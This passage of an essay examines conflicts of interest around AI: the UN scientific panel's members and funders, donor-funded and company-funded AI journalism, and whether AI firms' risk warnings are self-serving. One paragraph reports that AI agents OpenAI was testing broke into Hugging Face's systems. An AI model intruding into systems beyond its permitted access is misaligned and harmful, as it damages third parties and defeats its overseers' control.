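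But the philosophers' letter cites *Science* and *Nature* as models, two of the journals where Bak-Coleman and colleagues found many undisclosed ties. Philosophy journals that copied the rules without enforcing them could expect similar results. A checklist naming each kind of tie would help, because some authors believe that an old grant or a joint paper does not count. It should also be short, because a long declaration can obscure the one interest that matters, as a critic of the *JAMA* article on autonomous AI complained.

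The form should also ask for the original source of the money. Times Higher Education's *Force researchers to declare tobacco funding, scholars say* described nine papers with authors funded by a foundation that the tobacco company Philip Morris paid for. Only one paper explicitly named Philip Morris as the ultimate source.

Audits of past papers would catch some failures to disclose, but auditors relying on public records would miss most of the funding, as the check of editors' CVs showed. Companies could solve much of this problem by publishing a list of every academic they pay. American law already provides for a public register of gifts to doctors. When an audit finds an undisclosed tie in an old philosophy paper, a correction seems fairer than a retraction, because the author may not have broken any rule at the time.

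Some academics want to go further. Fossil Free Research's *Open Letter* asks British and American universities to ban fossil fuel companies from funding research on the climate problems those companies cause. Abdalla and Abdalla would let computer scientists take company money for technical work but require anyone who studies technology's effects on society to be financially independent. Their proposal sensibly targets the research where the conflict is greatest. But it would have to apply only to current ties, because a ban that covered past ones would have excluded 32 of the 33 researchers in their sample, as well as Mohamed Abdalla, who disclosed a past internship at Google.

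Reserving money for independent researchers would do more than disclosure to change which questions they study. A public agency could pay for work on persuasion or medical advice, which both companies and universities have neglected. Researchers would also need data, and the European Union's Digital Services Act lays the groundwork for mandatory access to online platforms' records. But governments have their own interests and can stop paying. In the United States, recent cuts have reduced or ended funding for some research on social media and misinformation. Researchers would be safer with several funders whose priorities differed.

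## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence to give governments an assessment of AI that did not come from the companies building it. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three years. They summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military, and present it to governments at an annual UN meeting. They are not allowed to tell governments what to do.

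More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for every seat. Euronews (2026) reported that several UN bodies, including the telecommunications agency, reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General then sent the Assembly a list of 40 names, one for each seat. The UN's *FAQ* says he looked for expertise in AI and a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and gave "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The panel's members elected two chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

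The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that AI is improving faster than anyone can test or govern it, and that a few companies and countries control most of its development.

### Members' jobs and outside interests

Some of the panel's members work for companies that develop AI, which contradicts the UN's (2026) launch statement that members are "independent of any government, company or institution". According to the UN's *Panel Members* page, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops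 its own AI models. At least five other members have founded or run smaller firms.

The UN seems to mean that members do not take orders. Each has promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. This promise would bar Barral from letting Google tell her what to write, but she would still have a conflict of interest because Google pays her salary, even if it never mentioned the panel to her.

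In September a reporter asked Barral about former employees of AI companies who had warned that AI might kill everyone. She answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", a view that also suits Google. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) stated her job alongside the quotation, so readers could take it into account. At the same event, Ressa and Bengio, who do not work for AI companies, also argued for a calmer debate.

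Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to work on safer AI, which will win grants more easily if governments fear losing control of the technology. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that LawZero received a British government grant of up to £697,756 from a research programme whose advisory board includes Bengio. The government says the board has no role in choosing who gets grants. But the board does guide the programme's direction, and when a member of the House of Lords asked what interests its members had declared, the government did not say in its reply. Kahl regards these as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio.

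The only conflict of interest that a government raised at the appointment vote was Neznamov's. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained and complained that Russia's nominee managed a state-owned bank. He is in charge of "Human-Centric AI" at the bank, Sberbank, which is a much smaller job than managing it. Ukraine was at war with Russia and might have objected to any Russian nominee, but Neznamov's job does give him an interest in what the panel says about AI.

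### The criticism from Umeå University

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown it was independent. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) first discussed funding. The report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the critics describe as rooted in technology wealth. The report does not give the amounts or any conditions, or distinguish cash from in-kind support.

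The amounts show how much a body depends on each donor, as they did with Larry Ellison's donations to the Tony Blair Institute. Without them, readers cannot tell how much losing Omidyar's money would harm the panel.

The critics also objected that the UN had not published the members' interests. Members must disclose them to the UN, and according to Kahl, officials assessed the declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal from discussions or decisions. The UN may therefore have handled the conflicts well, but outsiders cannot check this. Tucker and colleagues said that the missing information was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

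The critics' third complaint was that the panel relied heavily on evidence from AI developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do. Yet the panel had itself warned that AI companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mostly see the results the companies choose to share. The complaint is only partly fair. For example, the panel took the test scores in its main chart from Epoch AI, a research group that does not build frontier models (the most capable ones).

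The flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* gives a better example. According to the post, the panel based its account of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model on two Anthropic web pages and a blog post by a participant in Anthropic's programme for using the model. Anthropic and the participant both had a reason to make Mythos sound impressive. The post adds that the panel cited nothing from after the model's launch in April, although its report came out in July. The claims may still be true, but governments would have had more reason to believe them if they had come from a source with no stake in the model.

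Finally, Tucker and colleagues complained that the report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, in line with the research of some prominent members. This complaint has limited support in the report. Five of the eight main findings are about inequality between countries, the conditions that make AI useful, damage to shared reality, and human rights. The summary also mentions images of child abuse and harm to users' mental health before loss of control of AI.

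The complaint fits the panel's next publication better. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel made the break-in the subject of its first thematic brief, which the UN announced on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Three of the Umeå researchers, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), replied in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treated a company's poor security as a mystery about machines. They wanted more attention to OpenAI's legal liability.

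The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. The UN's announcement called neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and the brief discussed liability. But framing can still affect the remedy. A government that blames the agents' training will probably pay for research like LawZero's, while one that blames OpenAI's security may prefer fines. The panel could reasonably recommend addressing both training and security, since a company can be careless with a system that is also hard to control.

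The critics disclosed that Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that their laboratory receives grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it had received money from the Omidyar Network. Neither disclosure covered the critics' research on the social effects and regulation of existing AI, the subjects they wanted the panel to emphasise. That research is relevant to their priorities if Bengio's research interests are relevant to his.

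### Ties to people who funded AI companies

On 25 September, four days after the brief on OpenAI, the British news outlet Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had funded the companies it was assessing. Ahmed (2026) identified the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

The UN has reportedly acknowledged "conflicts", but this does not show that anyone did anything wrong. A body that requires members to declare their interests expects to find some conflicts. It would be far more damaging if the UN had missed these conflicts, or had found them and still let the members concerned write about the companies.

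Ties of this kind are harder to interpret than a salary from Google. If a panel member runs an institute that depends on a philanthropist who owns shares in Anthropic, the member has a reason not to annoy the donor, but it isn't obvious what would annoy him. He might want Anthropic to prosper, want strict rules for every AI company, or welcome criticism of OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Readers who knew about the tie would have a reason to check the member's claims, but would struggle to guess the direction of any bias.

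Such reports can hurt a panel even if its work is sound. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for panels of the world's science academies, warns that allegations of conflict can undermine reports by fully competent experts. The UN could have reduced this danger by publishing the ties itself.

### Three systems for declaring interests

Tucker and colleagues point to three international bodies that already deal with this problem. The table shows how each body's system would apply to the imaginary member whose institute depends on an Anthropic shareholder.

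| Body | What it does with declarations | Would it reveal the tie? |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency (EMA) | Publishes each expert's form in a searchable database | Probably, if the form names the donor, because anyone could look up his investments |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Discloses members' interests before meetings and reports | Possibly, and early enough for people to object, if the disclosure names the donor |
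| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Reviews confidential forms | Perhaps to the reviewers, but not normally to the public |

The IPCC's rules are the closest to the UN panel's current practice, but they are much more explicit. The IPCC's form (2024) covers pay, grants, investments, patents and unpaid posts. It includes support from any company or "other organization with an interest" in the subject. A salary from Google would plainly count. A grant from a charity might not, unless the expert knew that the charity's founder owned AI shares and considered those shares an interest of the charity.

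The IPCC reviews authors' forms before they start work. An author with a conflict can, for example, sell the shares that cause it or stay out of the relevant discussions. In exceptional cases, an author whose conflict cannot be resolved may continue if nobody else could make the same contribution, but the IPCC must then publish the conflict and the reasons for letting the author stay. The rules apply only to current interests, so a scientist who left an oil company last year may have nothing to declare.

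The EMA's system would have been the most likely to expose the ties that Byline Times reported. Finding an indirect tie requires knowing who funds the panel member and what else that funder has invested in. A committee that keeps the forms confidential has to know or find out both itself. If the form is public, a journalist or a rival scientist can supply the information about the funder's investments. Even a public form would fail if it let members name only the university or charity that passed the money on.

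Some experts will not want details of their finances published, and the IPCC says it tries to limit the burden of reporting so that people will still take part. But the UN had 65 applicants for every seat and could still fill the panel if a few withdrew. It could publish members' forms, as the EMA does, and also set up a committee with the IPCC's power to exclude people, since a searchable database does not by itself stop anyone from writing about their employer.

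The UN panel has no such public rulebook partly because governments could not agree on one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the founding resolution did not say how the panel would set its procedures, whereas a meeting of all member states sets the IPCC's. Its author, Tony Oweke, had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Giving governments such power also has a drawback. They approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, whereas the UN says that its AI panel's findings do not need UN approval.

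### What to do about experts with ties

Excluding everyone with ties to the AI industry would deprive the panel of knowledge hard to find elsewhere. By the panel's own figures, companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and developers can see things about their systems that outsiders can't. Many academics who study those systems also depend on companies or their investors for data or grants. But the panel does not need this expertise for every subject. Someone who studies children's rights or African languages can contribute a great deal without having worked on a frontier model.

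Companies can also advise the UN without having staff on the panel. Common Dreams reported in July that the UN and its telecommunications agency were convening a commission on AI that included the head of Amazon and had Salesforce's chief executive as one of its two chairs. Salesforce can make its case openly there, which weakens the argument for also having its chief scientist on the scientific panel.

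Recusal works well when a conflict concerns a narrow question. For the brief on OpenAI, the five members employed by Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Sberbank could have stayed out of the drafting, leaving 35 people to do it. Recusal works badly for an annual report that discusses frontier AI in nearly every chapter, because those members would have little left to do. They could still answer factual questions while others wrote the conclusions.

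A balanced team can help when its members' interests conflict. Barral's employer gains from confidence in AI, and Bengio's non-profit gains from concern about it, so each has a reason to notice the other's exaggerations. Balance doesn't help with an interest that all the members share. Almost everyone on the panel will benefit if governments decide that AI is important enough to need more research, and adding more AI experts would not change that.

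The panel would probably help readers most by publishing its members' disagreements. Its mandate is to record both consensus and disagreement, but its first report offers a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. If 30 members put the chance of some disaster at 1 per cent and the other ten put it at 30 per cent, the average would be about 8 per cent, which no member believes. A report that gave both estimates, with the members' names and interests, would let readers check whether the estimates correlated with who paid the members.

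The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, another project that Bengio has chaired, provides a precedent. Its principles say that authors should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. However, publishing dissent makes it easier for a government to pick whichever opinion suits it, and some members might be afraid to contradict an employer or a government under their own names. The panel could protect them by publishing only the number of members on each side, but readers could not then compare members' opinions with their interests.

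## Journalism paid for by outside funders

Journalists uncovered the Tony Blair Institute's dealings with Oracle and the UN panel's ties to AI investors, but newsrooms also take money from people with a stake in AI, including donors who fear the technology and companies that build it. Many news organisations are short of money, so this funding is hard to refuse.

### The NBC story and OpenAI's complaint

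In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was gathering evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk and wanted to know whether its critics had ties to competitors.

Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC. OpenAI objected to the source of the reporter's pay, not to the reporting. The pay came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that places journalists in newsrooms. One of Tarbell's donors was the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the risks of AI and which the story had mentioned. NBC quietly added a note about the connection.

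OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. NBC did not defend the arrangement on the record, though people familiar with it said the network's own editors supervised the reporter. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, said it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings.

Crosson had a point, since nothing in the dispute suggests that the story was wrong, and other outlets also covered the subpoenas. But NBC's readers should have learned of the connection on the day of publication, whatever OpenAI's motive for raising it. OpenAI was asking NBC who had paid, much as it had asked the non-profits.

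### How the fellowships work and who funds them

Tarbell's fellows spend three months in training and nine months reporting in a newsroom, and some stay for another year. According to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship* page, they earn between $75,000 and $135,000, depending on experience and the cost of living. Tarbell tests and interviews applicants before the newsrooms interview them. Hosts have included *Time*, Bloomberg, *The Guardian* and *The Verge*. Semafor, where Tani works, also had a fellow, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing anything by that person.

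Most of the money comes from one donor. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a grants database, lists about $26 million in donations since 2022.

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million | 88.9% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2.1 million | 8.1% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,000 | 2.3% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Others | $39,000 | 0.2% |

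The database relies on public sources, so it may miss some donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, manages the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute's donation probably did not pay NBC's reporter. The institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes a grant for a separate programme that funds established journalists to report on harms from AI. A restricted donation can still free up other income, as Larry Ellison's could at the Tony Blair Institute, but this one was less than 1 per cent of the total.

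NBC disclosed a minor donor because the story happened to name it. Coefficient Giving is a far more important donor to Tarbell, and Tani says it has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. NBC would have helped readers more by telling them that nearly all of Tarbell's money came from donors worried about AI.

Tarbell says it has two firewalls, one between its donors and its own work and another between itself and the newsrooms. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Tarbell names everyone who gives more than $10,000 and asks its partners to disclose its support. But Tarbell can only ask for this disclosure, and the NBC case shows that a newsroom may not consider a donor to its partner a conflict of interest until someone complains.

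Tarbell's own publication, *Transformer*, gives readers much more information about its funding and views than a fellow's article on NBC's website, which looks like any other NBC article. *Transformer*'s *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the publication's main funder and promises to disclose the relationship in any story about a funder. It also states the publication's belief that AI may soon reshape society and could pose serious risks, and it bars staff from owning shares in the companies they cover.

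### Whether the donors' money slants the coverage

An editorial firewall can stop a donor from changing an article, but the donor can still influence who gets to write it. Tarbell advertised its 2025 fellowship on a forum for effective altruists and said its ideal applicants were "concerned about the potential risks" of advanced AI. In its 2026 notice, it asked instead for people who were "thinking deeply" about AI's implications. In both notices, Tarbell said that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which is closer to how campaigners see journalism than to how most editors see it.

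Tarbell says it selects for journalistic excellence and an understanding of AI, not ideology. This may be true, and worried people can be excellent reporters. But if a donor pays for 16 more reporters and most of them already think AI is dangerous, readers will see more stories about danger. Company grants can tilt academic research in much the same way, without changing anyone's conclusions.

The only review of the fellows' work is rough. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* looked at articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Other stories dealt with deepfakes, cheating, eating disorders and data centres' energy use. The *Examiner*, a conservative outlet, gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, though many journalists without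 donor funding also write about deepfakes.

The *Examiner* also found some favourable stories. A fellow at the *South China Morning Post* reported that AI had made research at a Chinese technology company more efficient and, a few days later, that flattery by chatbots might harm people's mental health. Tani adds that fellows have criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. A fair test would have people rate articles by fellows and by colleagues who cover AI in the same newsrooms, with the bylines removed. It would also help to check what each newsroom covered before the fellow arrived.

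Tarbell is about to become more influential. In October 2026 it promised newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027, after committing about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, names the first two recipients. A team at NPR that covers power and influence will get $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a new show by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton made in partnership with NPR, will get $480,000. NPR has criticised *The Washington Post* for not disclosing its owner's interests, and will have to make similar disclosures.

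Recipients of Tarbell's funding keep control of their reporting, and Tarbell's priorities include AI's benefits as well as its risks. Tarbell also wants investigations of how AI companies and their political allies influence Washington. Coefficient Giving tries to influence AI policy too. Tarbell could show its independence by paying for an equally thorough investigation of its largest donor.

Funders of critical journalism have different concerns. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* announces funding of up to $25,000 each for nine journalists to investigate subjects such as surveillance and the building of data centres. It accuses technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting stories about extinction, a danger that worries many of Tarbell's donors. Each fellow must plan how communities and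 policymakers will use the findings, so the centre is paying for influence as well as articles.

### The Guardian and the Omidyar Network

In February 2026 *The Guardian* launched "Reworked", a series on how AI is changing work, in partnership with the Omidyar Network. The network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, had announced in April 2024 that it owned nearly 50,000 shares in Anthropic. *The Guardian* did not tell readers about the shares at first, and the note it later added did not give the number.

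The complaint came from the political right. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* quoted critics at two other conservative groups, the Media Research Center and Protect the Public's Trust. One of them attacked "far-left billionaires" who pay for journalism. They were right that *The Guardian* had left out something relevant, though their politics may explain why they chose that paper.

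*The Guardian* replied that the series was "fully and completely editorially independent from its funding sources", and that a strict firewall separated revenue from the decisions of reporters and editors. The Omidyar Network pointed to the newspaper's statement that its own journalists commissioned and produced all the work. Neither reply explains why the note about the shares was initially missing.

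As with the UN panel's ties to AI investors, it is hard to say which way the shares would bias the coverage, especially since the Omidyar Network also funds many critics of technology companies. This was a failure of disclosure, but critics of the series did not identify a sentence in it that favoured Anthropic, so there is no sign that the coverage was distorted.

Omidyar's money also reaches other outlets. Proof News' *Donors* lists the network among its supporters and adopts the standards of the Institute for Nonprofit News, which require outlets to maintain a firewall and publicly name anyone who gives $5,000 or more. Under those rules, readers learn who funds an outlet, but not what else the funder owns. Readers of *The Guardian* knew the network's name from the beginning but would have had to look up its investments themselves.

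### Money from AI companies

AI companies pay many publishers for the right to use their articles. OpenAI lists Axios, the *Financial Times*, Condé Nast, Hearst and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, as partners. A media executive whose company had signed with OpenAI told the Columbia Journalism Review in August 2026 that if the payment feels fair, "you say yes". A publisher that hopes to renew such a deal has a reason not to annoy the AI company. *The New York Times* has had the opposite interest since it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission.

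Some publishers disclose deals with AI companies in their articles. After signing with OpenAI in 2024, Vox Media began adding a line about the agreement to articles about OpenAI. Vox Media owns *The Verge*, which has hosted Tarbell fellows, so a *Verge* article about OpenAI could involve money from both OpenAI and the Tarbell fellowship.

The only evidence so far on whether licensing deals change coverage is anecdotal, and some of it is encouraging. OpenAI pays the publishers of both the *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. But when it bought a talk show in April 2026, the *Financial Times* reported a price that OpenAI would not discuss, and the *Journal* reported that the show's staff would help with OpenAI's communications and marketing. Researchers could compare each publisher's articles about OpenAI before and after it signed a deal, with publishers that never signed as a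 control group.

OpenAI also gives money to newsrooms directly. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft each gave $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits for their products to a fellowship programme run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI added another $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits in September 2026. A week later, Tarbell promised newsrooms the same amount.

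The Lenfest fellows mostly help newsrooms use AI, while Tarbell's fellows write about it. The head of the institute said the programme would help newsrooms "explore, implement and advocate for AI business solutions", according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024). A publisher that builds its business around a company's products has a secondary interest in that company, even if its reporters never meet the fellow. The investigative newsroom ProPublica joined the programme in 2025.

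Advertising creates a similar conflict of interest. Tani notes that independent newsletter writers often sell their own advertisements while covering companies, and that podcast hosts can charge more for reading an advertisement aloud because listeners trust them. Listeners who hear the sponsor's name still can't tell which stories the host skipped to keep that sponsor.

### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

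OpenAI bought TBPN, a talk show on which John Coogan and Jordi Hays discuss technology and business for three hours every weekday. Its guests have included Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the deal was about "accelerating the global conversation around AI".

The *Financial Times* put the price OpenAI paid for TBPN in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Even $100 million would be nearly four times the total Manifund lists for Tarbell since 2022. The show had only 58,000 subscribers on YouTube, though many more people may have watched it elsewhere. It was on course to earn more than $30 million from advertising in 2026, with Google's Gemini among its sponsors, according to Net Influencer's *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN to expand AI communications strategy*. But OpenAI is winding down the advertising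 business, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*. OpenAI presumably bought the show for its influence on people in the technology industry.

The contract guarantees TBPN's editorial independence, and Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts "to go any easier on us". However, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) reported that the show would answer to Chris Lehane, the OpenAI head of global affairs who also oversees its economists. The hosts therefore have the same conflict of interest as the economists, but it is more serious because the show's staff help with OpenAI's marketing and the show has lost its other sponsors, leaving OpenAI as its only source of income.

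Martin Peers of the technology news site The Information thought the promise of independence was irrelevant because TBPN had never done hard-hitting stories. KQ2 quotes him asking, "Independence for what purpose?" He was probably right that viewers would lose little scrutiny of OpenAI. They may lose more when the hosts discuss Anthropic or Google, since praise and criticism of a rival now come from an OpenAI subsidiary. Viewers can allow for this if they know who owns the show, but those who see only a short clip on social media may not know.

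### Whom journalists quote

Companies can influence the news without paying anyone. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of *New York Times* articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 per cent worked in the commercial technology industry, and the rest came from government, universities, charities and elsewhere. Technology companies employed 61 per cent of the people mentioned, and civil society organisations employed 3.5 per cent.

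Barakat also found that the newspaper described people from the industry simply as "AI experts", but in one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". It often presented academics and campaigners as sceptics, sometimes without naming them.

The study covers one newspaper for three months, and Barakat does not report the number of articles. An article about a new product will usually quote the company that made it, and a quotation is not an endorsement. Someone at a technology company may also be quoted criticising a competitor. Barakat works for a firm that studies the politics of technology and offers to discuss how to diversify sources. Tech Policy Press, which published the analysis, has received money from the Omidyar Network. But the percentages come from a simple count, and it is striking that *The New York Times* drew two-thirds of its quotations from the technology industry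 when it had just sued OpenAI.

The most likely reason is that company sources make a reporter's job easier. Suppose a company shows a reporter its new model a day before release and provides test results, an executive to interview and a customer who likes the product. The reporter then calls a professor, who has not seen the model and can offer only general cautions. The article will contain specific claims from the company and vague doubts from the professor, even though both sources were honest and the reporter tried to be fair.

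An AI company that gives reporters early access to a model also decides when the story appears and what it is about. Articles on a release usually cover whether the new model beats its rivals, and rarely whether a hospital or a school should buy it. A reporter who wants early access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, a secondary interest that no newspaper would disclose under an article. Editors could weaken this interest by waiting a few days for outsiders to try the model, but their competitors would publish first.

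## Warnings about AI risk from people who build or fund AI

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to find out when the systems do not. They depend on AI companies for access even more than reporters do, because much of their work requires examining or retraining the most capable models, which only the owners can permit. Many of them therefore work for the companies whose products they assess.

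Safety researchers at AI companies usually receive shares as part of their pay. Suppose a researcher owns $5 million of shares and finds a fault that delays a product and cuts the company's value by 4 per cent. The finding costs her $200,000 and costs her colleagues money too. But she also has an interest in finding danger, because her team exists only as long as the company thinks its models might be dangerous. She has a conflict of interest, but readers can't tell from it which way her work is likely to lean.

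Outside researchers have milder versions of the same conflict. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, needs their cooperation to do so, and its staff can expect job offers from them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions that one member of a METR team assessing Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

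### Donors who invested in Anthropic

Philanthropists pay for much of the safety research outside the companies, and several of them were early investors in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune backs Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of this research, invested in the $124 million round that Anthropic announced in May 2021. So did Eric Schmidt, whose foundation Schmidt Sciences also funds safety research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, led the round.

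Some of the ties are personal. When Coefficient Giving granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025. The disclosure was unusually candid. It also gives an innocent explanation for many of these ties: few people took the danger seriously in 2017, and most of them knew each other.

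A donor's shares in Anthropic do not show which findings he would welcome, and the same problem arose with the UN panel. Giving the shares to a charitable foundation would stop him profiting personally, but the foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well, and everyone hoping for a grant would know that.

METR accepts no money from AI companies, and no donations made by their employees or at their direction. Without such bans, Anthropic's staff could become major funders of the groups that assess their employer, because the company has matched their gifts of shares to charity. But METR's rules do not exclude investors. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so some of its money probably comes from people who bought shares in a company it assesses. METR has still criticised Anthropic repeatedly, which is better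 evidence of independence than any rule. It could also disclose which donors own shares in AI companies.

### Two opposite accusations

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of what AI might become. David Sacks responded by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, or getting the government to write rules that suit a particular business. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Other sceptics regard the warnings as advertising. They argue that saying a system could threaten humanity suggests it is powerful enough to be worth buying.

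Many safety advocates suspect the opposite, that AI companies play down the danger because a frank account would frighten customers and give regulators a reason to delay new models.

The accusations lead to different predictions about how a company will behave.

| Behaviour | If warnings are advertising or regulatory capture | If companies understate danger |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a risky model | The company publicises the danger but gives up little revenue | The company sells the model and says little about the danger |
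| Informing investors | Warnings mostly convey how powerful the product is | Warnings are vague about the company's own models |
| Proposing laws | The rules are hard for smaller rivals to meet | The rules leave the company free to do as it likes |
| Assessing risk in private | Private assessments are calmer than public ones | Private assessments are more worried than public ones |

A company could also exaggerate the distant dangers of AI in general while understating the present dangers of its own products. Comparing a company's private assessments with its public ones is the best test, because the private ones would be less alarming if it were exaggerating a danger and more alarming if it were understating it. Outsiders seldom get the chance to make this comparison.

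### Mythos Preview and the share offering

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The announcement brought Anthropic a lot of attention, and sceptics suspected it was a publicity stunt.

The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so the warning had substance, though the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic did give up some sales, but only for about two months. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This is consistent with Anthropic having believed its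 own warning and also benefited from it.

Anthropic's IPO filing is harder to interpret. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted its statement that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News put the length of the risk section in its headline, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the filing's risk factors the "wildest" in IPO history and charted how many words technology companies had devoted to risk in such filings. Anthropic used 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta.

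American companies that sell shares to the public must describe the significant risks, and investors can sue over an omission, so lawyers include almost every risk. The quantum computing company Quantinuum came second in Mills's chart with 50,400 words, although few people think it threatens humanity. The length of Anthropic's list mostly reflects legal caution. The sentence about existential risk also protects the company from lawsuits, and it doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is.

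The filing somewhat weakens the theory that warnings about AI risk are advertising, because a company that was only pretending to be afraid would have little reason to repeat them in a document where false statements can lead to prosecution. It would be more useful to know how dangerous Anthropic thought its current models were, but the filing's warnings are too general to show that.

### The laws Anthropic has supported

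Sacks's charge was partly about state laws, so an obvious test is SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed in September 2025. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes nearly every start-up, so Anthropic's endorsement is poor evidence of a plan to crush small competitors.

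A subtler version of the charge still holds. Anthropic already published safety plans, so a law requiring everyone to do so was a small burden for it and a larger one for less careful rivals. But any company that adopts a good practice early gains this way when the practice becomes compulsory.

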